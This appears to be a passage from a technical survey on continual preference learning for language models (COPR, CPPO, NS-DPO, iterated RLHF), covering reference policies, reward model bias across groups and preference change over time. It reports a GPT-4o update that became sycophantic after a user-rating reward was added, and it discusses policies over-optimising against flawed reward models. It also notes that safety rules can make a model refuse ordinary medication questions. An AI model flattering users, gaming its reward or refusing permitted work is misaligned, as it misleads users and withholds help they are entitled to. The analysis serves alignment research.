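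The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The team measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of responses. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

| Penalty | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 |
| α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
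| α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 |

The best setting reduces the mismatch by 29%, to 1.57, and on OPT-1.3B by 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. But 1.57 is still large. A model would get the same score if it always chose an answer to which the reward model gave a 21% share. The values of α also suggest that the code applies the threshold to individual tokens, since no 100-token answer has a probability of 0.3. If so, the proof for whole answers doesn't fully cover the tested method.

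The answers also became more than twice as long, which is predictable because longer answers have more possible wordings and add more entropy. For the same reason, the uniform reference has its own bias, since a view that people can express in many ways would receive more total probability than an equally popular view with few wordings.

### Starting each round from a different policy

Besides serving as the reference, a previous policy supplies the weights from which the next round starts. Wolf and colleagues varied this starting point in iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They compared three ways to begin a round:

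- returning to the initial fine-tuned policy;
- continuing from the last policy;
- averaging the weights of the last policy and its own starting point.

Returning to the initial policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the last round often became over-optimised by the second round and did not recover. In the third and fourth rounds, their average score from the large judge never rose above zero. Policies that used the same sampling of preference data but returned to the initial weights improved every time. Averaging gave steady gains but did not match returning to the initial policy, and it did not correct the worst over-optimisation.

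COPR always starts from the last policy, which was the starting point that performed worst. That result applies only partly to COPR, because COPR has no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. It applies more directly to CPPO, which does have one.

Training the reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample of constant size. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of successive models did not work as well as training on all the data. With 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest of them came close by the fourth round. Larger reward models also helped the policies that started from averaged weights, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that these could eventually equal or overtake policies that restart from the initial policy.

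Their results provide little evidence about how the strength of the KL penalty matters. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 added a penalty of only 0.02. Returning to the initial policy probably helped because it discarded over-optimised weights, rather than because it strengthened the pull towards the reference during training.

### What resetting the reference changes

A developer could also keep the latest weights and change only the reference. The closed-form solution shows how each choice would change the A/B log-odds if training reached the optimum.

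| Reference for task *T* | Log-odds after task *T* |
|---|---|
| Previous policy | ℓ₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*_T |
| Initial policy, with only the latest reward | ℓ₀ + *g*_T |
| Initial policy, with one reward learned from all the data | ℓ₀ + the pooled reward gap divided by β |
| Uniform distribution over answers | *g*_T |

Resetting the reference to the initial policy doesn't remove the starting odds from the target, but it does remove earlier feedback unless the developer keeps the old data or adds constraints such as COPR's. Using a weighted average of old policies' log-odds as the reference doesn't remove the starting odds either, because the average still contains ℓ₀ in full. Wolf and colleagues used the averaged policy as the reference in their weight-averaging runs. Averaging weights differs from averaging log-odds, but it also combines models trained from the same initial policy.

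The reference can weaken the starting odds only if it contains information from outside this chain or is made flatter than the initial policy. For example, taking the square root of the initial probabilities and rescaling them would halve the log-odds and reduce A's probability from 0.80 to 0.67. Doing this to whole answers would also make nonsense more probable, so the developer would need a filter for plausible language, such as the threshold that Xiao and colleagues use.

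### The case for a strong anchor

The initial policy contains most of what the model knows about language, and a few thousand comparisons could not replace this knowledge. When training removed the reference completely, perplexity reached 2,344. Even with the threshold, perplexity more than doubled at α = 0.1, where training dropped the reference for too many answers. At α = 0.5, it rose only from 4.82 to 5.08, while the mismatch fell by 27%. Training must therefore make some use of the reference to keep the model fluent, though not necessarily all of the reference's odds.

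An anchor also limits how far a policy can exploit a faulty reward model. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the large judge's score collapsed below zero once the divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. A stronger penalty or earlier stopping could have kept the policy out of that range. This argument applies more to PPO and CPPO than to COPR.

The anchor also has a statistical justification. The optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The prior never disappears, but enough consistent evidence outweighs it. Fitting each new target in turn works this way, because ten agreeing groups have ten times the effect of one. Under the 1/*i* weights, ten such groups have only about three times the effect, so the analogy gives less support to COPR's ideal objective.

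Whether the prior should have this much influence depends on the question. When people disagree about the boiling point of water, what the model learned in pre-training is good evidence about who is right. But the frequency of blunt replies in old training text is weak evidence of whether users want blunt or gentle ones. Xiao and colleagues accordingly call for preference matching only on questions without a single correct answer. COPR applies one β to both kinds of question, so a developer who reduces the prior's influence on matters of taste also reduces it on matters of fact.

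## How a reward model passes on one group's preferences

Early training can influence every later update through a learned reward as well as through the initial policy. If a reward model learns from one group's comparisons and then scores answers for everyone, that group's preferences also affect what the policy learns from other people's questions. The size of this effect depends on where a method uses a learned reward.

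### Where a learned reward enters

| Method | What ranks or scores the answers to new prompts | How a first group's preferences can affect them |
|---|---|---|
| COPR with human labels | people | through the previous policy and the replay memory |
| COPR with a scoring head (2023) | people at first, then the scoring head | through the head's rankings |
| CPPO | a reward model, updated on each new dataset | through whatever the update leaves unchanged |
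| Iterated RLHF | a reward model, retrained on all the data | through the group's share of the pooled comparisons |

In the 2025 version of COPR, people rank the candidate answers for every task, and a fixed rule turns the ranks into scores. A second group still ranks its own answers, but the previous policy already reflects the first group's preferences, which leads to the order effects described earlier. The choice of annotators can also introduce bias. Zhang and colleagues concede that the values in their data, which come from groups such as native English speakers, may be "influenced by specific cultural and social norms".

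The scoring head in the 2023 version, the scoring module described earlier, could rank unlabelled answers. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the ranking loss while the policy was fitting its targets. COPR then treats the head's ranking as if people had supplied it. It assigns evenly spaced scores based only on that ranking, so it treats two answers that the head scores 0.01 apart the same as two that the head scores 3 apart.

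CPPO and iterated RLHF use the reward model's scores directly. Both methods also train the reward model on new human comparisons, so a later group can correct it. CPPO limits this correction by penalising changes to important parameters. In iterated RLHF, if the first group supplied most of the comparisons, its preferences dominate the reward until other groups have supplied enough comparisons of their own.

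### How a minority disappears from the labels

Suppose that people disagree about how to answer health questions. Of 100 annotators, 70 prefer a blunt answer, A, and 30 prefer a gentle one, B. With a scoring head, the majority's preference can spread as follows:

1. The developer collects the annotators' comparisons, 70 for A and 30 for B.
2. The head learns one score for each answer. The gap that best fits the data is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in A's favour.
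3. New health questions arrive without labels. The head ranks the blunt answer first every time, so the labels are now 100% for A.
4. COPR turns these rankings into targets and trains the policy on them.
5. The policy writes fewer gentle answers. If the developer uses it to generate the next candidates, few of them are gentle.
6. The next annotators mostly compare one blunt answer with another. Even if they all prefer gentle answers, their comparisons contain little evidence of it.

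Step 3 loses the most information. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities for A and B, with β = 1 and fixed scores of ±0.5. If people had labelled the new questions, 70% of the targets would give A a probability of 0.73 and 30% would give it 0.27. The policy with the lowest fitting loss on this mixture gives A about 0.61. With the head's rankings, every target gives A 0.73. Although people's preferences haven't changed, the minority's answer therefore ends up with a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.39.

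Repeating the process increases the difference. The table shows the case where each round uses the previous policy as its reference, fits only the newest targets, and draws both candidates from the current policy.

| Machine-ranked rounds | Probability of a blunt answer | Pairs with one blunt and one gentle answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9% |
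| 5 | 0.993 | 1.3% |

If a new group then compared 10,000 pairs of answers from the policy after five rounds, only about 130 would pair a blunt answer with a gentle one. Also drawing answers from older models would produce more of these pairs. Bai and colleagues similarly deployed several versions of their model at once to keep their data varied.

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a method that uses the scores themselves can preserve the 70/30 split only at β = 1, the case Xiao and colleagues call preference matching. At β = 0.1, the starting value in CPPO's main experiment, the same score gap gives the blunt answer a probability of 0.9998.

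A reward model trained without annotators' identities contains no information about who disagrees, even if it fits the reward gap perfectly. If 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B, the totals are the same as if all 100 people chose A 70% of the time. A policy that always gives A would consistently displease 30 people in the first case, whereas nobody has a firm preference for B in the second.

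### Tests across 18 subject areas

The 18 reward models that Zhang and colleagues used to group the domain benchmark's subject areas also provide evidence of how well a learned reward transfers. The researchers tested each model on all 18 areas and measured the drops in accuracy. For example, reward models trained on the group that includes anthropology and general explanations did much worse on the group that includes legal advice, baking and veterinary questions.

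The matrix is evidence that learned rewards don't transfer fully between subjects, but its drops may overstate the problem. Each drop compares a model's accuracy on another area with its accuracy on its own, and some areas may be harder to predict. For example, if a legal model scored 75% on legal questions and 65% on baking questions, the matrix would record a drop of 10 points, even if a model trained on baking also scored 65% on baking questions. Comparing both models on the baking questions would avoid this overstatement.

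To test the scoring head, Zhang and colleagues trained COPR on human labels for the first six areas. The head, rather than people, then ranked the existing SHP answers for later areas. SteamSHP, the benchmark's usual evaluation model, scored the final policies.

| Rankings used in training | Areas 1–6 | Areas 7–12 | Areas 13–18 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from people | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
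| One group of six areas ranked by the head | 0.881 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| Two groups of six areas ranked by the head | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.887 |

Replacing the human labels for 12 of the 18 areas lowered the result by only 0.010 on average, and replacing them for six areas improved it slightly. The head's rankings may be more consistent than people's, which would help training. Chance is also a plausible explanation for the improvement, since the table gives no spreads and COPR's later results on this benchmark had a spread of about 0.010.

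Zhang and colleagues also do not report how a policy trained only on the first six areas would have scored on the other 12, so it is unclear how much the policy learned from the head's rankings. If such a policy would have scored close to 0.88 on those 12, the machine-ranked data added little.

A small loss between subject areas is weak evidence that the head would work for groups that disagree. The SHP data contain collective preferences, so each pair has one preferred answer and any minority preferences within an area are missing. The areas also seem to have much in common. Later training improved average scores on earlier areas in all three runs, by 0.015 to 0.033, which would be unlikely if the areas rewarded opposite qualities. A head trained to favour clear and relevant answers to anthropology questions can reasonably favour them for baking questions too.

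Average scores can hide a serious failure when groups disagree. Suppose two groups agree on 95% of questions and the head reproduces the first group's choices perfectly. It would then be right for the second group 95% of the time, but wrong for that group on every disputed question. SteamSHP might miss the problem because it also gives each answer one score. It was trained on all 18 areas, so its scores can show that a policy suits one subject badly, but they can't represent two groups who want different answers to the same question.

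A better test would have two groups rank the same answers, train the head on one group's rankings and report its accuracy separately on the pairs the two groups ranked differently. Zhang and colleagues reused existing answers, so their experiment also provides little evidence about the last two steps of the path, in which the policy changes which answers people compare.

### What the base model contributes

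Even comparisons from a perfectly representative group would not fully determine the reward. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of language model affects the reward model's scores. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the reward model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Earlier work had applied this technique to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom".

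To see whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models on 54 versions of the prompt. They compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". When a prompt asked for something good, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43).

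The underlying language models show the same contrast in the probabilities they assign to these words, even before instruction tuning. This suggests that the contrast comes from pre-training.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Experiments on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, suggested that offsetting the difference takes about 100,000 or more.

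More data may not always remove the bias a reward model inherits from its language model. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, but that team's training method was designed to preserve the language model's abilities and may also have preserved its bias.

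The largest dataset in COPR's task benchmark has 35,200 training samples, so a scoring head trained on it would have far fewer than 100,000 comparisons to offset the base model's preferences. The 100,000 figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one contrast in values and mostly from one-word answers. However, Christian and colleagues point to earlier results with longer answers that followed the same pattern.

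A bias in the reward can build up in a way that the initial policy's preferences do not. Suppose that every round's reward model adds the same unwarranted amount *b* to the gap between A and B. In the notation of the previous section, where *g*ₜ is now the unbiased reward gap divided by β, the log-odds after *T* rounds are

$$\ell_T=\ell_0+g_1+\dots+g_T+\frac{Tb}{\beta}$$

Each round adds the effect of the reward's bias to the starting log-odds ℓ₀. With *b* = 0.2 and β = 0.5, five rounds would raise A's probability from 0.50 to 0.88 even if people had no preference between the answers. If iterated RLHF returned to the initial policy each round, the bias would be added only once and A's probability would be 0.60. New comparisons should reduce *b* over time, so the formula describes the worst case, in which the bias persists.

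Changing the reference policy or its penalty would not solve this problem. Christian and colleagues argue that fixes such as the one Xiao and colleagues proposed address only half of the bias, because the reward model is also biased.

### Whose opinions get higher rewards

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models represent, which a contrast between love and freedom does not show. She compared seven open reward models with the views of demographic groups. She converted survey questions into multiple-choice form and used each reward model to score every option. The scores give a distribution over the options, with each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

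Elle scored how closely this distribution matched each group's answers, from 0 for the greatest possible difference to 1 for a perfect match. The answers came from two datasets, OpinionQA and PRISM. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys and the responses of 60 groups. PRISM contains people's feedback on conversations with language models, along with details such as their age, education and religion.

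How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was fairly consistent across models on OpinionQA, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

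The measure itself could account for part of this pattern. A reward model that scores all options nearly equally has a nearly even distribution, which matches any divided group well. On an ordered question with three options, equal scores would have a match of 0.925 with a group that split 40%, 35% and 25%, but only 0.625 with one that split 80%, 15% and 5%. Some groups may therefore rank higher because their members disagree more. Elle's results show consistent differences between groups under this measure, but not that the reward models learned one group's opinions.

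Elle also tested a simple remedy, telling the reward model whose views to represent. The added text was a description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a question and answer about the person's background. None of these reliably improved the match with the intended group, and most reward models did better without them. On a test of stereotypes, the added text made two reward models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

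Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently. The size of the effect on a finished policy is unknown because Elle did not train language models on the rewards.

### A changed reward signal in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, a widely used model. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

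The policy trains on the combined reward, so changing the weights can reverse which answer earns more, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 2 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

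OpenAI released the new model after its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reaction. The live test was part of the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly when they first read it, both the training and the test will favour it.

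The case supports the view that a reward can favour people's immediate reactions over what they would want on reflection. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between groups, because OpenAI did not report which users had rated answers or whether other users would have rated them differently. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and the update included changes to memory and fresher data.

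OpenAI began restoring the earlier version four days after the rollout started. A developer who used COPR with a scoring head would have to restore the old policy and also find and delete any targets in the replay memory that were based on the bad rankings. Otherwise, later training would pull the policy back towards those targets.

### Remedies and their costs

Suppose the two groups in the health example also rate a third answer, C, which is frank but kind. The rewards below are invented.

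| Answer | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| B, gentle | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| C, frank but kind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would tend to favour A. A developer could instead train a separate reward for each group, so that the majority gets A and the minority gets B. This suits questions of taste, but the developer has to know which group each user belongs to, and many people don't share their group's typical view. T-POP avoids both problems by learning a reward for each user, but it has to ask every user for comparisons.

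Training a separate reward model for each group also divides the data. If a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 30% come from the minority, the minority's reward model has only 30,000 to learn from. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that the base model's preferences could still have a considerable effect with that much data. The smallest groups' rewards might then reflect pre-training more than the groups' own opinions. Sharing most parameters between the reward models would reduce the data each needs, but would also bring back some of the majority's influence.

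A distributional reward predicts how much people's reactions to an answer vary, as well as their average. In the example, A has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92, while C has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of zero. A developer could subtract half the standard deviation from each average, which would lower A's score to −0.06 and leave C's at 0.3. Alternatively, the assistant could ask the user a question whenever the predicted disagreement was large.

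Estimating this spread requires several people's judgements of the same answers, which most preference datasets lack. The spread also does not show who disagrees. On factual questions, penalising disagreement could favour a vague answer over a correct one that some annotators wrongly rejected.

A worst-group objective trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst:

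$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]\Big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r*_g is the reward for group *g*. Ignoring the KL penalty, this objective selects C in the example. Without C, it would mix A and B equally, so that each group got its preferred style half the time.

Comparisons do not put different groups' rewards on a common scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 2 to all of the minority's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but its rewards for A, B and C would become 1, 3 and 2.3. The lower of the two groups' rewards would then be 1 for A, −1 for B and 0.3 for C, so the worst-group objective would select A instead of C. The developer must therefore choose a common zero point and scale, and that choice can determine which group has more influence. A worst-group objective can also give a very small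 group, or one with harmful demands, a veto over everyone else. The estimates are also noisy, so the group with the lowest estimated reward may simply have the least data.

Collecting new labels from each new group is the most direct remedy for a scoring head trained on another group's preferences. The developer can check the machine rankings without replacing them all. If a new group labelled 400 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the head on 70% of them, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a large disagreement. The developer should compare the agreement rate with how often members of the group agree with one another, since the head can't be expected to agree with them much more often than that. Checking ten groups would take 4,000 labels, and more if the developer wanted separate results for disputed topics.

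The check works only if the sample contains answers the group might prefer, so some candidates should come from older models or from people. The instructions given to annotators also affect the labels. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that project managers and clients often choose which values the labels should prioritise. If the instructions tell everyone to reward bluntness, recruiting people who prefer gentle answers may hardly change the labels.

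## Telling a forgotten preference from a changed one

A model that stops following an old preference may have forgotten something people still want, or it may have learned that they now want something else. Backward transfer, which compares a model's present scores on old tests with its earlier ones, falls in both cases, and COPR's constraint doesn't distinguish between them either.

### Four reasons for a lower score

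Suppose a developer trains a model to give blunt answers to health questions because the first annotators preferred them. After further training, the model gives gentle answers more often. There are four possible explanations.

| What happened | Example | What a new test should reward |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost a preference that still holds | Training on film reviews softened its tone, but the annotators still want blunt answers | blunt answers |
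| The same people changed their minds | After using the model for a year, the annotators prefer gentle answers | gentle answers |
| A new group disagrees with the old one | Hospital patients prefer gentle answers, and the first annotators still prefer blunt ones | whichever the user prefers |
| The old labels were wrong | The annotation page swapped its two buttons, so it recorded votes for gentle answers as votes for blunt ones | gentle answers |

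Losing a preference counts as forgetting only if the preference still holds. Suppose the old test has 100 questions, all labelled in favour of blunt answers, and the model's agreement with these labels falls from 90 questions to 60. Backward transfer is then −0.30, whichever of the four explanations is correct. But if the annotators have changed their minds about every question, the model's agreement with their current preferences has risen from 10 to 40.

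A developer can check whether preferences have changed by showing the first annotators the same pairs again. If they confirm their old choices while new annotators disagree, the two groups want different things. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) distinguishes a change in who the stakeholders are from a change in what existing stakeholders value. If the first annotators reject the old labels, either they have changed their minds or the labels were wrong. The developer needs annotation records or the annotators' explanations to find out which.

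People also contradict themselves without changing their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If everyone departed equally often, two answers from the same person would differ 11% to 32% of the time. A developer who finds that annotators reverse 15% of their choices on difficult questions therefore has little evidence of a real change.

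Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Their study lasted at most two weeks. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This figure doesn't account for how often ratings move that far without an event, so the share of events that changed someone's preferences is probably lower.

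### COPR's constraint after a change of mind

Zhang and colleagues note that the objective for a new task often contradicts the constraints from old ones, which they regard as catastrophic forgetting. That is reasonable when people still hold the old preference, but when they have changed their minds, COPR treats the correction as forgetting.

In the running example, the stored target gives answer A a probability of 0.916. Suppose the policy has matched this target exactly, so the threshold for the next task is zero. The same people now prefer B, on the same prompt and just as strongly, so the new target returns A's probability to 0.80. The drift from the old target would then be 0.383, the same as the fitting loss before the policy learned the first preference. This exceeds the threshold, as would any smaller move; even lowering A's probability to 0.90 produces a drift of 0.015. The constraint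 holds only if the policy does not adapt to the new feedback on this pair, even though the new target is modest and still favours A.

In practice, COPR would learn part of the change because its multipliers are finite. The squared penalty has zero slope at an exact fit, so it barely opposes the first small steps towards the new target. Without the likelihood loss, A would settle at about 0.87 with a multiplier of 1, as it did with two opposing groups, and at about 0.91 with a multiplier of 10. At the step size in the 2024 version, a multiplier starting at 1 would rise to at most 1.2 over 400 steps, so a result near 0.87 is more likely for this pair.

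An imperfect fit lets the policy move towards 0.80 only if the policy overshot the target in the first round. From 0.94, for example, it could fall to about 0.88. If it had reached only 0.88, the threshold would be 0.063, but any move towards 0.80 would still increase the drift and violate the constraint.

COPR averages drift over all remembered prompts of a task, which adds further slack because a better fit on some prompts can offset a change on others. Suppose people changed their minds about 100 of the 1,760 remembered prompts from the first task. If the policy adopted the new target on all 100, and each was like the example, the average drift would rise by only 0.022.

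If the new feedback concerns different prompts, the constraint may not resist it at all. The constraint's effect does not depend on whether people still hold the old preference. A constraint loose enough to let the model follow a change of mind also lets it forget just as much of a preference that people still hold.

### When an old preference should hold

Safety behaviour is the clearest case for keeping an earlier preference. If a model has learned to refuse requests for help with a robbery, and later users reward it for helping, the developer should keep the refusal. The latest feedback isn't necessarily the best informed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that a judgement made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of an answer appear later. For example, someone who likes a reassuring answer about a symptom may think differently after seeing a doctor.

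This argument only works if the developer names the behaviours that should persist and has a reason to keep each one other than that the model learned it first. COPR instead protects a random sample of everything the model has learned, including preferences about tone that nobody would defend on safety grounds.

The argument for revision is that people should not have to live with norms that they, or their predecessors, have abandoned. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, add that an outdated assistant may also hold its users back. In their model, *V* stands for a user's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *E* for the values that would best suit present conditions. Without social influence and random changes, the rules are

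$$V_{t+1}=V_t+s(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t),\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+m(V_t-M_t)$$

where *s* is the assistant's influence on the user, *w* is how fast the user learns from experience, and *m* is how fast the assistant updates. If conditions change at a constant speed *v*, all three eventually move at that speed. The assistant then trails the user by *v*/*m*, and substituting this into the first rule gives the user's own lag:

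$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{s}{m}\right)$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.05, users lag five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. Their feedback would then partly reflect the assistant's outdated estimate of their preferences, so a developer could mistake that feedback for evidence that they still hold the old preference.

The model supports revision partly because it is built on the assumptions that some set of values suits present conditions and that people benefit from moving towards it. Tomašev and colleagues make no ethical recommendation, and they acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary.

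*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that values taken from data at one moment can leave a system permanently misaligned, and that the system should keep revising its values by learning from people's moral discussions. This requires a way to tell an improvement from a mere change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests judging a new value from the point of view of the person who holds it, and a new norm from that of the community. A better norm might, for example, help a group cooperate more reliably. A click on one of two answers contains almost no information about whether a new value or norm is an improvement.

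The evidence needed for a revision should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If a developer wrongly switches from blunt to gentle answers, users are annoyed until the next update. If the developer wrongly drops a refusal, someone could be injured, so that change should require much stronger evidence.

### Discounting old comparisons

The simplest way to favour new preferences is to give old comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a factor that shrinks with age:

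$$L_{\text{NS}}=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here *h*ᵢ is DPO's scaled gap for pair *i*, *t*ᵢ is the time of the comparison, *T* is the present, and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

Suppose people reverse their preferences for the last 20 of 100 time steps. Ordinary DPO would mostly learn the old preferences, because 80% of the comparisons favour them. With γ = 0.95, the new comparisons have 65% of the total weight, so the new preferences prevail.

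The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and tested whether the policy ranked new pairs of answers according to the latest preferences. In one dataset, the preferences shifted gradually from American opinions on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In a second dataset, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model's choices to another's. NS-DPO's lead reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and affected most pairs. When there was no switch, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

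The results show that discounting works when the developer wants only the latest preferences. They provide little evidence about retention, because the tests did not check whether the policy still satisfied the earlier ones. The experiment with national opinions also simulated change over time by replacing one country's opinions with another's. Americans would not have changed their minds, so a model that served both countries would have got worse for one of them.

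γ is also hard to choose. On a dataset whose labels switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would rarely know. Their theoretical guarantee, which covers a simplified class of policies, also assumes a known limit on the total change in preferences. For a given total change, halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the standard methods they cite, which assume fixed preferences.

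In the same dataset, discounting improved safety because the safety labels came last. The loss weights each comparison only by its age, so if the order were reversed, it would discount the safety labels just as quickly. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from the first of 100 steps has 0.6% of the weight of one from the last. A preference that everyone still holds would therefore fade if nobody had restated it recently.

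Weighting by evidence avoids some of this. *SAGER* (2026) describes a recommendation system that keeps a written list of each user's preferences. The system records a new preference with low confidence after one observation, and downgrades an initial high-confidence preference only after several contradictions. A developer could do the same in preference training by keeping an old comparison at full weight until several people have contradicted it. This would also filter out some of the random reversals that Keswani and colleagues measured, but it would respond slowly to a real change and need repeated judgements of similar pairs.

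### Adding context to the prompt

Neither form of weighting suits a disagreement between groups, because both groups' preferences are current. It is better to add the relevant context to the prompt, such as "the user is a hospital patient who prefers gentle explanations". COPR would then have separate targets for the prompt with and without that description, and a single policy could match both. As with separate rewards for each group, the developer has to know which description applies to a user.

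A description in the prompt helps only if the model learns to act on it. Son and colleagues added the time step to the prompt and found no meaningful improvement over ordinary DPO. They tested on a time step absent from training, so the model would have had to extrapolate. A description of the user may be easier to learn from, but this result is a reason to test whether it is.

### Deleting and relabelling stored comparisons

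If an old label was wrong, the developer can delete or correct it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes unlearning, which removes information without necessarily replacing it, from editing, which aims to put a known replacement in its place.

Suppose the annotation page recorded a preference for A when people had chosen B. Deleting the pair from COPR's memory stops COPR from training the policy towards 0.916, but the policy has already learned the wrong preference, and the deletion doesn't correct it. Later targets may also contain the mistake, because COPR computed them from policies that had learned it.

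Relabelling gives the policy a new target. The developer can compute it without the old policy if they kept the scores used to build the original target. The wrong label added 1 to the log-odds of A, and the correct one would have subtracted 1. Subtracting 2 from the stored log-odds therefore gives the correct target for A, which is 0.595.

Correcting the target in memory may still have little effect. COPR would measure the next threshold from the current policy, whose distance from the corrected target is 1.32, so the existing error would satisfy the constraint. The penalty would pull the policy toward the corrected target but would not require the policy to reach it. Training on the corrected pair as new data would be safer.

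If a method uses a reward model, as CPPO does, the developer also has to correct that model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes two stages. The first reduces the influence of the selected comparisons on the reward model. The second fine-tunes the policy against the revised reward on the affected prompts, while limiting how much the policy changes on others. This could avoid full retraining, but the developer must already know which comparisons to remove.

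Preferences are much easier to correct when they are stored outside the model's weights. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent keeps an explicit memory of each user's preferences. When a user's favourite drink changes, the agent revises that entry.

### Protecting a named set of rules

Safety rules, unlike outdated preferences, need to be preserved. A developer using COPR could keep the rankings that represent them in a separate memory and set their threshold permanently, so that small losses could not accumulate from task to task. For the pair in the example, a permanent threshold of 0.06 would keep A's probability between about 0.88 and 0.94.

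The upper limit makes no sense for a rule, because there is no harm in the model refusing more reliably to help with robberies. The developer should penalise only a fall in the safe answer's probability. COPR compares only the stored candidates, so the model could satisfy the constraint and still write a harmful answer that is not among them. Checking the answers the model generates and rejecting any update that fails would be a stronger safeguard than the penalty alone.

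Protected rules can also be wrong. A rule written to prevent dangerous medical advice might make the model refuse ordinary questions about medication. The developer needs a procedure for changing such a rule, with a named person responsible for the decision, so that a run of user ratings can't change the rule automatically.

### Benchmarks with outdated preferences

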